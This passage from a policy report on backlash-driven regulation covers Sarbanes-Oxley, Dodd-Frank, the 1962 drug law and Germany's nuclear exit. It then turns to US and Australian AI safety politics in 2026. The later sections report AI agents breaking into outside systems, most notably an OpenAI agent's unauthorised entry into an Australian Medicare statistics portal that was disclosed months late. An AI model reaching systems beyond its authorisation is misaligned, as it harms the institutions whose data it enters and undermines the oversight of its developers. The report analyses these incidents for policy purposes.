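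House Democratic leaders are considering a special committee to speed up work on AI regulation in 2027, and both men want seats on it. Trump could still veto any bill it produced, as he opposes stricter rules because he thinks they would help China catch up. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so a federal law in the next two years would need either Trump's consent or many Republican votes.

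## How well rules written in a backlash work and last

Legal scholars disagree about laws that Congress passes in a backlash. Roberta Romano argues that they are badly made and very hard to repeal. John Coffee argues that they are often the only chance to restrain a powerful industry, which soon weakens them. Their evidence comes mostly from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the Enron fraud, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the banking crash. The American drug law of 1962 and Germany's nuclear phase-out help test whether their claims hold outside finance.

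### Romano's case against Sarbanes-Oxley

*The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) examined four of the act's rules on how companies run themselves. The act was too new to judge by its results, so Romano mostly used research on companies that had already adopted similar practices by choice.

| Rule | Studies Romano reviewed | Senators who raised it, of 53 who spoke |
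|---|---|---|
| Only independent directors may sit on the committee that oversees the audit | 16, of which 10 found no benefit, 5 found one and 1 was mixed | 8 |
| Auditors may not sell certain other services to companies they audit | 25, of which 19 found that such sales did no harm | 21 |
| Companies may not lend money to their executives | 1, which found that loans slightly raised executives' shareholdings | 6 |
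| Chief executives and finance chiefs must vouch for the accounts | 2, which disagreed | 9 |

Congress paid these four rules little attention. More senators talked about longer prison sentences than about any of them, and nobody in the House debates mentioned audit committees or loans. A late amendment that the Senate did not debate replaced a duty to disclose loans with a ban on them. The ban on selling other services revived the proposal that Arthur Levitt had to weaken in 2000. The accountants and business groups who might have pointed to the contrary research had lost their influence after Enron.

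Romano's evidence is strongest on auditors who do other work for the clients they audit. Before the act, an expert panel examined 126 audits, including 37 in which the auditor did such work, and found no case where that work had made the audit worse.

The evidence on audit committees is much less clear than a count of the studies suggests. Ten of the sixteen found no benefit, but four of those ten measured companies' general performance, not the honesty of their accounts, which Congress wanted to improve. Of the other twelve studies, six found no benefit, five found one and one was mixed. Romano rejects three of the five favourable studies as flawed. But the count cannot show that the rule was useless. If independent committees do reduce misreporting a little, and each of the twelve studies had an even chance of detecting it, about six would find no benefit, which is what happened.

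Romano also leaves out the act's largest change, a new board to oversee auditors. The article therefore shows only that Congress added some poorly examined provisions to the bill, a narrower criticism than its title implies.

Small companies had the best reason to complain. In a survey of finance chiefs, companies with annual revenue below $25 million expected to spend about $222,000 each on outside help with the act's rules on internal controls, the checks a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. That is 0.9 per cent of revenue for a company with $25 million in revenue, compared with 0.06 per cent for one with $5 billion, but only ten small companies answered. Romano wanted to make all four rules optional and to have Congress review, after a fixed period, any law it passes in an emergency.

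### Replies and later evidence

In *Criticizing the Critics*, Brown (2006) concedes that the act was unevenly drafted but holds that it seems to have improved how companies govern themselves. Brown argues that the attacks on the act were so fierce because it went against an academic belief that states compete to offer companies the best corporate law. Romano relies on that belief in arguing that if investors had wanted the four rules, some state would already have adopted them.

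Spence and Prentice (2007) also replied to Romano in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*, using the economist Mancur Olson's theory that small, organised groups defeat large, scattered ones. If Olson is right, the states' inaction proves little, because managers can lobby a state legislature far more easily than thousands of shareholders can.

Congress's haste only partly explains the most expensive part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The law required auditors to "attest to" managers' own assessment of their internal controls. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) explains that the new oversight board turned this into a full audit in 2004, two years after the scandals. The board later relaxed its standard, Dodd-Frank exempted the smallest companies, and Congress exempted many newly listed ones in 2012. *Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short*, on the CLS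 Blue Sky Blog, makes a related objection, that many of the most disputed reforms after 2008 came from technical bodies that had time to deliberate.

Later research supports parts of both positions. The economist Peter Iliev compared companies just above and just below the size at which the internal-control rules first applied. Companies that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, but their audit costs rose sharply, and on balance the rules lowered their market value. In 2014 the law professor John Coates and the accounting scholar Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies of the act. They found that costs had fallen over time and financial reporting seemed to have improved, though the evidence that the act caused the improvement was weak. They could not say whether the act had done more good than harm. Romano was right about the process and about small companies, but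 no one has shown that the act as a whole deserves her label "quack."

Dodd-Frank fits the complaint about ready-made proposals somewhat better. Romano (2014) points out in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* that the act largely left alone Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage firms whose losses had contributed to the crash. Yet it made manufacturers report whether their products contained minerals from conflict zones, which had nothing to do with the crash. Davis (2015) reports that the legal scholar Stephen Bainbridge found no research behind the act's requirement for independent pay committees.

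### The drug amendments of 1962

In December 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on the drug industry, mainly about high prices. He later proposed requiring companies to share their patents with competitors after three years and to prove that their drugs worked. By the summer of 1962 a Senate committee had removed most of the provisions the industry disliked.

Thalidomide, a sedative sold in dozens of countries, caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 children. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had refused to let it onto the American market. The *Washington Post* told her story in July 1962, and in October President John F. Kennedy signed a stronger drug bill, which both chambers had passed unanimously. Companies now had to show "substantial evidence" from controlled studies that a drug did what they claimed. The FDA also had to approve each drug explicitly, whereas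 under the 1938 law a drug could go on sale if the agency did not object in time.

The law fitted neither the complaint about drug prices nor the thalidomide scandal that helped it pass. It no longer included the patent-sharing plan, which addressed prices. Its efficacy test would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative, and Kelsey had already kept the drug out using powers the FDA gained after the Elixir deaths. Kefauver had a proposal ready and the scandal let him pass part of it, much as Romano describes, but that is little evidence of whether the proposal was good.

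The economist Sam Peltzman thought the 1962 US drug law did consumers more harm than good. In 1973 he used the size of the drug market before 1962 to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. His estimate was about 40 a year, roughly the earlier average, but companies introduced only about 16. Peltzman then looked for signs that the law had kept people from wasting money on useless drugs. If doctors had often prescribed such drugs before 1962, they should have abandoned many of them after trying them. He found little sign of this and concluded that the law cost consumers as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug purchases.

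Critics questioned both halves of the calculation. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and companies may have been running out of easy discoveries. Thalidomide had also made them more cautious. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter later showed that FDA reviewers were already considering efficacy in the 1950s, which makes it harder to compare the years before and after the law.

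Britain is a better comparison because it did not require proof of efficacy until the 1970s. The economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If American research productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's anyway, the American rules roughly halved it. That is a large effect, but much smaller than the full decline.

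A more basic weakness in Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is that many patients recover whatever they take, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for years without noticing, which is why controlled trials exist. The FDA had outside experts review some 3,400 products that had reached the market between 1938 and 1962, and eventually judged about 1,000 of them ineffective. The law probably slowed innovation, but it also removed far more useless medicine than Peltzman supposed. Nobody has convincingly weighed the two effects together, partly because there is no record of the good drugs that companies never developed.

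### What closing Germany's reactors cost

The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated the cost of Germany's reactor closures after Fukushima. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from German power plants to predict how much each plant would produce under given conditions. They then used it to simulate the same years with the closed reactors still running. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity.

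Their 2019 working paper put the cost at about $12 billion a year. More than 70 per cent of that came from about 1,100 deaths a year caused by air pollution. The version published in 2022 lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion, still mostly from pollution. Even generous estimates of the benefit from avoiding nuclear accidents and waste were well below the cost.

The pollution estimate is persuasive, but a comparison with Germany's earlier timetable would give a smaller figure for the harm added by the reaction to Fukushima. Germany had already planned a phase-out in 2000, so many of the reactors would have closed within a decade or so anyway. The harm also came from closing reactors before coal plants. A backlash removes the danger people are angry about, which may not be the largest one. Germans had protested against nuclear power for forty years, but there was no comparable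 movement against coal smoke, which killed more people.

### The regulatory sine curve

Coffee traces a cycle he calls the "regulatory sine curve" back to the collapse of the South Sea Company's shares in 1720. A crisis makes the public angry enough to overcome the financial industry, and legislators pass strict rules. Then attention moves elsewhere, and the industry lobbies to loosen the rules piece by piece.

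Olson's work again explains why rules written in a backlash often don't last. Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, argues that investors are too scattered to organise themselves, so they need a crisis and a "political entrepreneur" willing to do it for them. Banks stay organised after the entrepreneur moves on, so the rules weaken, first through lax enforcement and timid implementation, then through changes to the law.

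Dodd-Frank provides several examples:

- **Bankers' pay.** The act told regulators to curb bonuses that encourage reckless risks. They drafted rules in 2011 and again in 2016, and had adopted neither by 2018.
- **Large banks.** The act applied its strictest supervision to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, with support from both parties, which released about two dozen banks.
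- **Trading.** The Volcker rule stops banks from trading for their own profit. The 2018 law exempted banks with less than $10 billion in assets, and regulators proposed looser terms for the rest.
- **Consumer protection.** Congress cancelled the new consumer bureau's policy on car loans.

Some of this loosening was sensible. Coffee thinks the $50 billion threshold was probably too low, but warns that $250 billion may be too high, because Countrywide, the mortgage lender at the centre of the 2008 crisis, would have fallen between the two. Silicon Valley Bank, which also fell between them with about $209 billion in assets, collapsed within days in March 2023. In its review, the Federal Reserve mostly blamed the bank's managers, but also found that the looser regime had weakened supervision. It is uncertain whether the old rules would have saved the bank, because rising interest rates brought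 it down and the official stress tests of the time gave that risk little weight.

Romano's "iron law" predicts the opposite, that a crisis law will be hard to revise or repeal because American politics has so many vetoes. Romano and Coffee are both partly right, because a statute is hard to remove but an industry can stop regulators from carrying it out. Congress has not repealed Dodd-Frank, but the section on bankers' pay never took effect. By July 2014 regulators had missed 45 per cent of the act's 280 deadlines and had not proposed almost a quarter of the 398 rules it required. Romano blames intensive lobbying as well as the complexity of the task, which is close to Coffee's account.

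Regulation also follows the sine curve only loosely. Parliament's restrictions after 1720 lasted about a century, the American securities laws of the 1930s went about fifty years before much loosening, and parts of Dodd-Frank lasted only a few years. Because the cycle can be any length, the theory is hard to disprove. Regulation does not return to where it started, either. Coffee accepts that the remaining Dodd-Frank bank rules are stricter than those that came before.

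Coffee suggests that the laws of the 1930s lasted longer because the villains of the 1929 crash were more vivid and better matched the remedies. After 2008, banks could also argue that looser rules would make loans easier to get, which voters and politicians like. The European Union took longer to act after the crisis but had not retreated by 2018. Coffee's explanation is that no single election there can give control to a party that wants to undo the rules. The obstacles that delay a law can therefore also make it harder to repeal.

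In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), which follows American reforms after they passed, the political scientist Eric Patashnik found that a reform lasts if it changes the industry so much that its old opponents cannot regroup. After Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, new carriers entered, weak ones failed, and few survivors wanted the old system back. The tax reform of 1986 closed many loopholes but left intact the groups that had wanted them, and Congress soon began to create new loopholes. Most of Patashnik's cases did not begin with a scandal, so they show how reforms survive in general but not whether reforms passed in anger do worse.

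### Large changes that reverse themselves

Budgets let researchers study reversals in large numbers. In *Corrective policy reactions*, Flink and Robinson (2018) examined spending in more than 1,000 Texas school districts over nearly twenty years. Unusually large increases were followed by unusually large cuts, and cuts by increases, far more often than chance would predict. *Do governments maintain major policy changes?*, the researchers' own summary published by Cambridge University Press, adds that the reversal usually comes the next year and undoes only part of the original change.

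This pattern could mean that governments overreact and then correct themselves, as Jones and Baumgartner's model of friction would allow, but one-off expenses would also produce it. If a district's spending per pupil rises from $5,000 to $6,500 for a single purchase and then returns to $5,100, the data show a rise of 30 per cent and a cut of 22 per cent, even though the district was not correcting an overreaction. School boards also have to set a budget every year, while a legislature can leave a statute alone indefinitely. The study is a reason to expect some reversal after a large change, but it does not show how often governments scale back regulations.

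### Food, drugs and cars

Several of the best-known backlash laws have lasted and grown. The Meat Inspection Act of 1906 still puts federal inspectors in slaughterhouses, and Congress tightened the drug rules passed the same year in 1938 and 1962. Companies complained for decades that the FDA took too long to approve drugs. In 1992 Congress responded by letting the agency charge them fees and hire more reviewers, which shortened the wait without dropping the requirement to show that a drug works.

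The vehicle safety law of 1966 has lasted too. Road deaths in the United States fell from about 5.5 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023. The rate had been falling for decades before the law, so the law did not cause all of the decline. Government researchers estimated that vehicle safety technology saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, over half of them through seat belts, though manufacturers had fitted some belts before any standard required them. Peltzman argued in 1975 that people drove more dangerously because they felt safer, which cancelled the benefit. Most later studies found that riskier driving offset much less of the benefit than he claimed.

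Even the car law had one quick reversal. Regulators required most new 1974-model cars to have a device that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement within about a year. The rest of the law survived, probably because drivers hardly noticed changes such as stronger door latches and steering columns that collapsed in a crash.

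### Relying on courts and general law

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that people greet a new technology with wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the legislation usually does more harm than the technology. This is because legislators cannot know how a technology will develop, large companies shape the rules to suit themselves, and agencies struggle to update outdated rules. Dickinson would instead rely on existing law, such as liability for injury, contract law and criminal law, and let judges adapt it case by case.

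The case for relying on courts instead of new statutes has some merit. Parents are already suing chatbot companies under existing law, and a judge's mistake binds fewer people than a legislature's. The fear that companies will capture new legislation is also realistic, given Amazon's reported part in Virginia's privacy law.

But courts generally act after someone has been harmed, and victims must be able to identify who caused the harm, which Equifax's victims seldom could. Federal law also bars many of the general claims Dickinson would rely on, as the patients suing UnitedHealth found. And judges can be slow to adapt. In 1966, the year Congress passed the vehicle safety law, a federal appeals court held in *Evans v. General Motors* that a car maker had no duty to make its cars safer in a crash. Another appeals court took the opposite view two years later. By then, cars had been killing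 people for more than half a century, and the statute had already changed what the public expected of manufacturers.

General law works best where the injury is obvious and the victim can afford to sue. A drug that might cause birth defects calls for a regulator like Kelsey, who can block it before anyone is hurt.

### What separates the rules that last

A comparison of these laws suggests four features that help a rule survive. Each has at least one exception.

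| Feature | Rules that lasted | Rules that eroded | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established companies gain from the rule, or have already paid to comply | Meat inspection; drug approval; car safety standards | Limits on bankers' pay | Large banks had paid to comply with the Volcker rule and still wanted it loosened |
| The main duty takes effect without a long series of further rules | The 1938 ban on selling new drugs without a safety review | Dodd-Frank's section on pay | Car safety, where regulators had to write every standard |
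| The public would notice if the protection disappeared | Drug approval; meat inspection | Supervision of medium-sized banks | The board that oversees auditors, which few voters have heard of |
| The rule does not annoy the people it protects | Collapsible steering columns | The seat-belt device of 1974 | Drug approval, which makes some patients wait for treatment |

Whether established companies support a rule probably matters most to how long it lasts, because it determines whether anyone with money is still lobbying for repeal ten years later. A meat packer gains from a government stamp that reassures customers, and a drug company that has paid for its trials does not want competitors to skip theirs. A bank, by contrast, gains immediately from a lower capital requirement, and its customers may also get easier loans.

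A rule that established companies are happy to keep may also protect them from new competitors, as Dickinson warns, so its survival does not prove that it serves the public. How quickly a law passes is also a poor guide to how long it will last. Congress approved the 1962 drug law less than three months after the *Post*'s story and has kept its central requirement for over sixty years. It spent almost two years on Dodd-Frank but began to cut it back within eight years.

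## What a backlash would mean for AI safety policy

Most opponents of data centres worry about power, water and noise, and many parents worry about what chatbots say to their children. A *frontier safety rule* addresses severe risks from the most capable AI models, such as a model escaping its developer's control or helping someone make a biological weapon. It would not lower an electricity bill, reverse an insurer's refusal or get a 23-year-old hired. A backlash could therefore produce many new laws that do nothing about severe risks.

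It could also affect frontier rules in four ways:

- attention spreads from everyday harms to severe ones;
- legislators attach safety provisions to a popular bill about something else;
- everyday harms use up the time and goodwill that rules on severe risks would need;
- Congress passes a weak federal law and overrides stricter state laws in return.

### Frontier laws in three states

California, New York and Illinois passed frontier AI laws without any obvious push from public anger. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, became interested in AI safety through Bay Area salons on the subject, according to Claims Journal. Governor Newsom vetoed Wiener's first bill in September 2024 and signed a stripped-down version, SB 53, a year later. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in late 2025. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, modelled on both laws,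 on 6 July 2026, as Dougherty (2026) reports in *Illinois Governor Signs AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*.

The Illinois law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models take enormous computing power to train. They must publish a framework explaining how they identify and assess "catastrophic risk", which includes incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. They must also report dangerous incidents to the state within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases. California allows 15 days for most incidents, but it also protects employees who report serious dangers. None of the three states requires a company to get permission before releasing a model.

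Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, which may be enough to set a national standard in practice. The laws are sweeping but not abrupt by this report's definitions, and they came more from persistent legislators than from a backlash. No single event triggered them, and few people outside the field had complained about catastrophic risks from AI before 2023.

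### The warnings of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into outside websites and computer systems. In early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the warnings revived bills members of Congress had already drafted.

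Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted to require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed the broadest bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require public safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

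No bill passed, even though a trigger, finished bill texts and sponsors from both parties made this look like a policy window. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that neither party had united behind a plan. President Trump called the danger a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves. The House was also about to leave for a six-week recess. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Senator John Kennedy predicted that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably until the new Congress.

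Kennedy tried anyway, with a narrow bill for a kill switch that companies would control themselves. The Senate blocked it, according to the Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill failed on 29 September when Ted Cruz objected, as Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Both senators had asked for unanimous consent, which a single colleague can refuse, so the failures don't show how many senators were opposed. Senate talks on a bipartisan bill had also stalled, and by the end of the month it was unclear whether negotiators could introduce one before the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

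The attention in September came mostly from incidents and warnings about AI itself, so it is weak evidence that anger about jobs or insurance carries over to AI safety policy. The bills' sponsors are better evidence, because several had also worked on an everyday harm.

| Member of Congress | Everyday harm | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley, Republican | Insurance denials; disclosure of AI layoffs | Federal testing of advanced models |
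| Richard Blumenthal, Democrat | Insurance denials | The same bill as Hawley |
| Mark Warner, Democrat | Disclosure of AI layoffs | The bill that Cruz blocked |
| Greg Casar, Democrat | A tax on AI companies to fund jobs | A ban on superintelligence |
| Bernie Sanders, independent | Public ownership of half of large AI companies | The same ban as Casar |

A politician who distrusts technology companies may take up both concerns from the start, so the overlap does not prove that one led to the other. But it means that public anger about everyday harms strengthens some of the people who want frontier rules. Claims Journal reports that Democrats in Ohio, Georgia and Florida also won in November after calling for stricter rules on AI and data centres.

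Sanders and Casar made the most drastic proposal when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. *Reason* reported in November that the bill would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on the bill or its rivals. In November Casar named a narrower goal for the next Congress, a ban on AI that builds better AI.

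### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a deliberately light one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". The accord promised four layers of controls, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, but set no dates.

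The dates came in December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to

- form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026;
- have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027;
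- aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by the same date.

The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Accord could reduce the pressure for a law, as the health insurers' retreat in 1999 may have done. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented the agreement as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

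It is too early to say that the Accord stopped any bill from passing, because Congress had stalled before the companies signed. Voluntary audits could even make a law easier to pass later, since a law requiring audits costs companies less once they have hired auditors and written standards.

### Popular bills and frontier provisions

A safety provision could become law as part of a bill that people already want, much as the meat law of 1906 passed as a rider to a spending bill. There is no sign that one was added to the state laws on insurance denials or to New York's moratorium on data centres.

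Obernolte and Trahan instead split up their proposal. In June they circulated a broad draft, the Great American AI Act, and in July they took out the frontier rules and introduced them separately, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. A bill about one subject gives opponents fewer reasons to vote no, but it also can't gain votes by being attached to a more popular cause.

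California's 2026 law on chatbots and children comes closest to combining child protection with frontier AI regulation, because it relies on risk assessments and independent audits, as frontier bills do. The audits cover harm to children, not dangerous capabilities, but they could still give auditors experience and get companies used to outside scrutiny.

Everyday harms may also crowd out severe ones. In mid-September the House passed a bill that would have state regulators consider charging data centres the full cost of the new power they need. That same week, eleven AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer were still waiting for a vote, including one on audits and incident reports for advanced AI (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But Trump's and Johnson's opposition is enough to explain that delay without crowding out. The power bill required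 little of anyone, and its sponsors did not have to overcome a president who denied that the problem existed.

The available experiments do not settle the matter either. Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings about extinction do not distract people from present harms, but they did not test whether stories about present harms make people less interested in extinction risk.

Popular anger has had a clearer effect on which state laws Congress is prepared to override. The FRONTIER Act would displace state frontier laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but leave child safety laws in force. Anthropic's draft bill would do the same. Few politicians want to override a law that protects children, but hardly any voters would notice the loss of a law on catastrophic risk. Protections against the harms that anger the public therefore last, while legislators can trade away the frontier laws in negotiations.

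### A federal law in exchange for pre-emption

Several proposals have included this bargain. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group cited in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators had a draft in September that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but also override state AI laws.

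On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's own AI safety bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Independent evaluators would check models and report imminent dangers to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape, and threatened to cause more than $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. These thresholds match California's (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

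Critics of Anthropic's draft bill objected mainly to its rules on who would check models and who could block them. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would hold evaluators to licensing standards, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgement or the evaluator's. The court would have to consider how a ban would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't require it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

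Calvin thinks the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, because it would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending one. The Commerce Department could never set its own standards for evaluators or for safe models, so stricter rules would require another act of Congress.

The court requirement is a reasonable protection, since a president who could block models at will might use the power against companies he disliked, and Trump has openly feuded with Amodei. But that risk only justifies having someone outside the administration decide. It doesn't justify leaving out one side of the question or forbidding better standards later. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on companies' security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. Anthropic told lawmakers that the wording on state laws was "not precise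 enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, considers this kind of exchange no better than no regulation. It warns that a federal law could require a few disclosures, bar states from requiring more, and so make companies' current behaviour look officially approved. It instead wants clear prohibitions on the worst uses of AI, testing before release and strong antitrust enforcement.

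ERISA supports the worry about pre-emption, since it left millions of workers without the protections their states had passed. But AI Now goes too far when it treats a weak law as always as bad as none. The drug law of 1906 was weak, and the agency that enforced it later drafted the stronger law of 1938. Much depends on whether the first law creates an agency that can learn and lets states keep experimenting. Anthropic's draft does poorly on both counts, while the FRONTIER Act does better, if only because its override of state laws would expire.

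Unlike several earlier triggers, the September warnings have not yet made the pending bills tougher. Hashim observes that Obernolte and Trahan wrote their bill when few voters cared about AI safety, and that the Anthropic draft that surfaced after the warnings was weaker than theirs.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines during a test run gained unauthorised access to a statistics service run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says the agent reached aggregate statistics and file names, with no indication that it saw patients' details (Mitchell, 2026, *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*). The government says the agent opened both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

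OpenAI did not tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this took "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. He called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. By November the government was planning a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

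The Medicare breach shows how a trigger could come from an AI system's own conduct. An AI agent went where it was not authorised to go, which is a mild form of the danger that frontier rules address, and it happened to an institution that every Australian knows. The anger was mostly about OpenAI's silence, which fits Di Tella and Dubra's idea that people react strongly to evidence of a firm's character. There were delays in Canberra too, according to emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

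Australia may also become the first country to combine rules for frontier AI with a response to a popular grievance. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that planned AI laws, expected from 2027, may require companies to report security breaches and tighten oversight of data centres. If parliament acts before late September 2027, the law will come within a year of its trigger. Even then, it would be abrupt by this report's definition only if complaints about AI are counted from well before ChatGPT.

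California's reporting rule might not have covered a similar breach. Most of its categories of reportable incident require death, injury or a clear increase in catastrophic risk, and reading health statistics causes none of these. Rules written for disasters can miss small incidents that anger people and might give early warning of larger ones.

### Whether to make common cause with public anger

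Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee welcome public anger as a force that can overcome a powerful industry. Their best evidence comes from cases like Dodd-Frank, where anger strengthened a bill that experts had already drafted. It is much less clear that anger helps when the experts' bill doesn't address what the public is angry about.

Some campaigners are trying to connect the two anyway. On 15 September, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders appeared at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington, where Trahan said her bill should be only the start. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement that wants an international agreement to slow AI down. The Engagious focus groups are somewhat encouraging for such campaigns, since listeners accepted a story that began with jobs and ended with catastrophe.

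Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued against this strategy in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), warning that the founders of a popular movement may lose control of what it demands. Germany's nuclear phase-out, which left deadlier coal plants running, illustrates the danger.

Whether safety advocates should ally with opponents of data centres depends partly on what the advocates want. The case for an alliance is fairly good for those who want to slow AI down, since almost any obstacle to new data centres helps them, although companies can build elsewhere. It is rather weak for those who want testing and reporting, because a moratorium on construction does little to advance either, and they may lose the industry as a potential ally if it comes to see all regulation as hostile.

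Other critics fear rules made in a panic. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, argued in Techdirt in 2024 that frightening predictions lead to extreme, vague bills that ignore trade-offs and that politicians later regret. Her examples are Wiener's first bill and the European Union's AI Act, whose lead author, Gabriele Mazzini, said its scope ended up too broad. She also lists proposals to restrict models above a fixed amount of computing power. One proposed limit would have banned the open release of Meta's Llama 2, a model that soon looked unremarkable.

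Part of this argument is now outdated. AI agents have since broken into real systems, so the case for rules no longer rests only on predictions. The point about fixed limits is still valid, because a ban that defines dangerous systems by a list of traits could become obsolete just as quickly, or cover models that people already use every day. Wiener's bills are a poor example of panic producing bad law, because the governor vetoed the first one and the legislature passed a narrower version a year later.

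### Does fear of a backlash discourage disclosure?

OpenAI's disclosure in September led to a public rebuke, an investigation and plans for penalties. Other companies may have concluded that silence is safer. But OpenAI kept publishing, and by 16 October it had described 19 cases of misbehaving agents, Fortune reported. It is unclear whether the reaction has discouraged disclosure, because outsiders can't count the incidents that companies have kept quiet about, and no study appears to have measured the effect.

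Public anger would matter if it changed whether a company disclosed an incident. Suppose disclosure does the company 10 units of harm, counting reputation, money and trouble, and hiding the incident does 40 if someone finds out. The company does better to disclose if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 25 per cent.

| Situation | Cost of disclosing | Cost if discovered | Company discloses if the chance of discovery is above |
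|---|---|---|---|
| Before the backlash | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Anger doubles both costs | 20 | 80 | 25% |
| Anger doubles only the cost of disclosing | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| The same, with heavy penalties for hiding incidents | 20 | 160 | 12.5% |

The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a backlash discourages disclosure only when people punish honest companies almost as harshly as secretive ones. Albanese complained about the delay, and that criticism should encourage companies to report sooner. Leaks should also encourage earlier reporting, because they make discovery more likely. On the day of the Accord, the *New York Times* revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

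### Preparing for the next window

**Drafting bills in advance.** Most successful reformers had a bill ready, as did the members of Congress who revived theirs in September. The drawback is that a draft can become outdated or reflect what seemed possible when there was less public pressure. Sponsors could reduce this problem by keeping a stricter version in reserve. Companies can prepare drafts too, and they have more lawyers.

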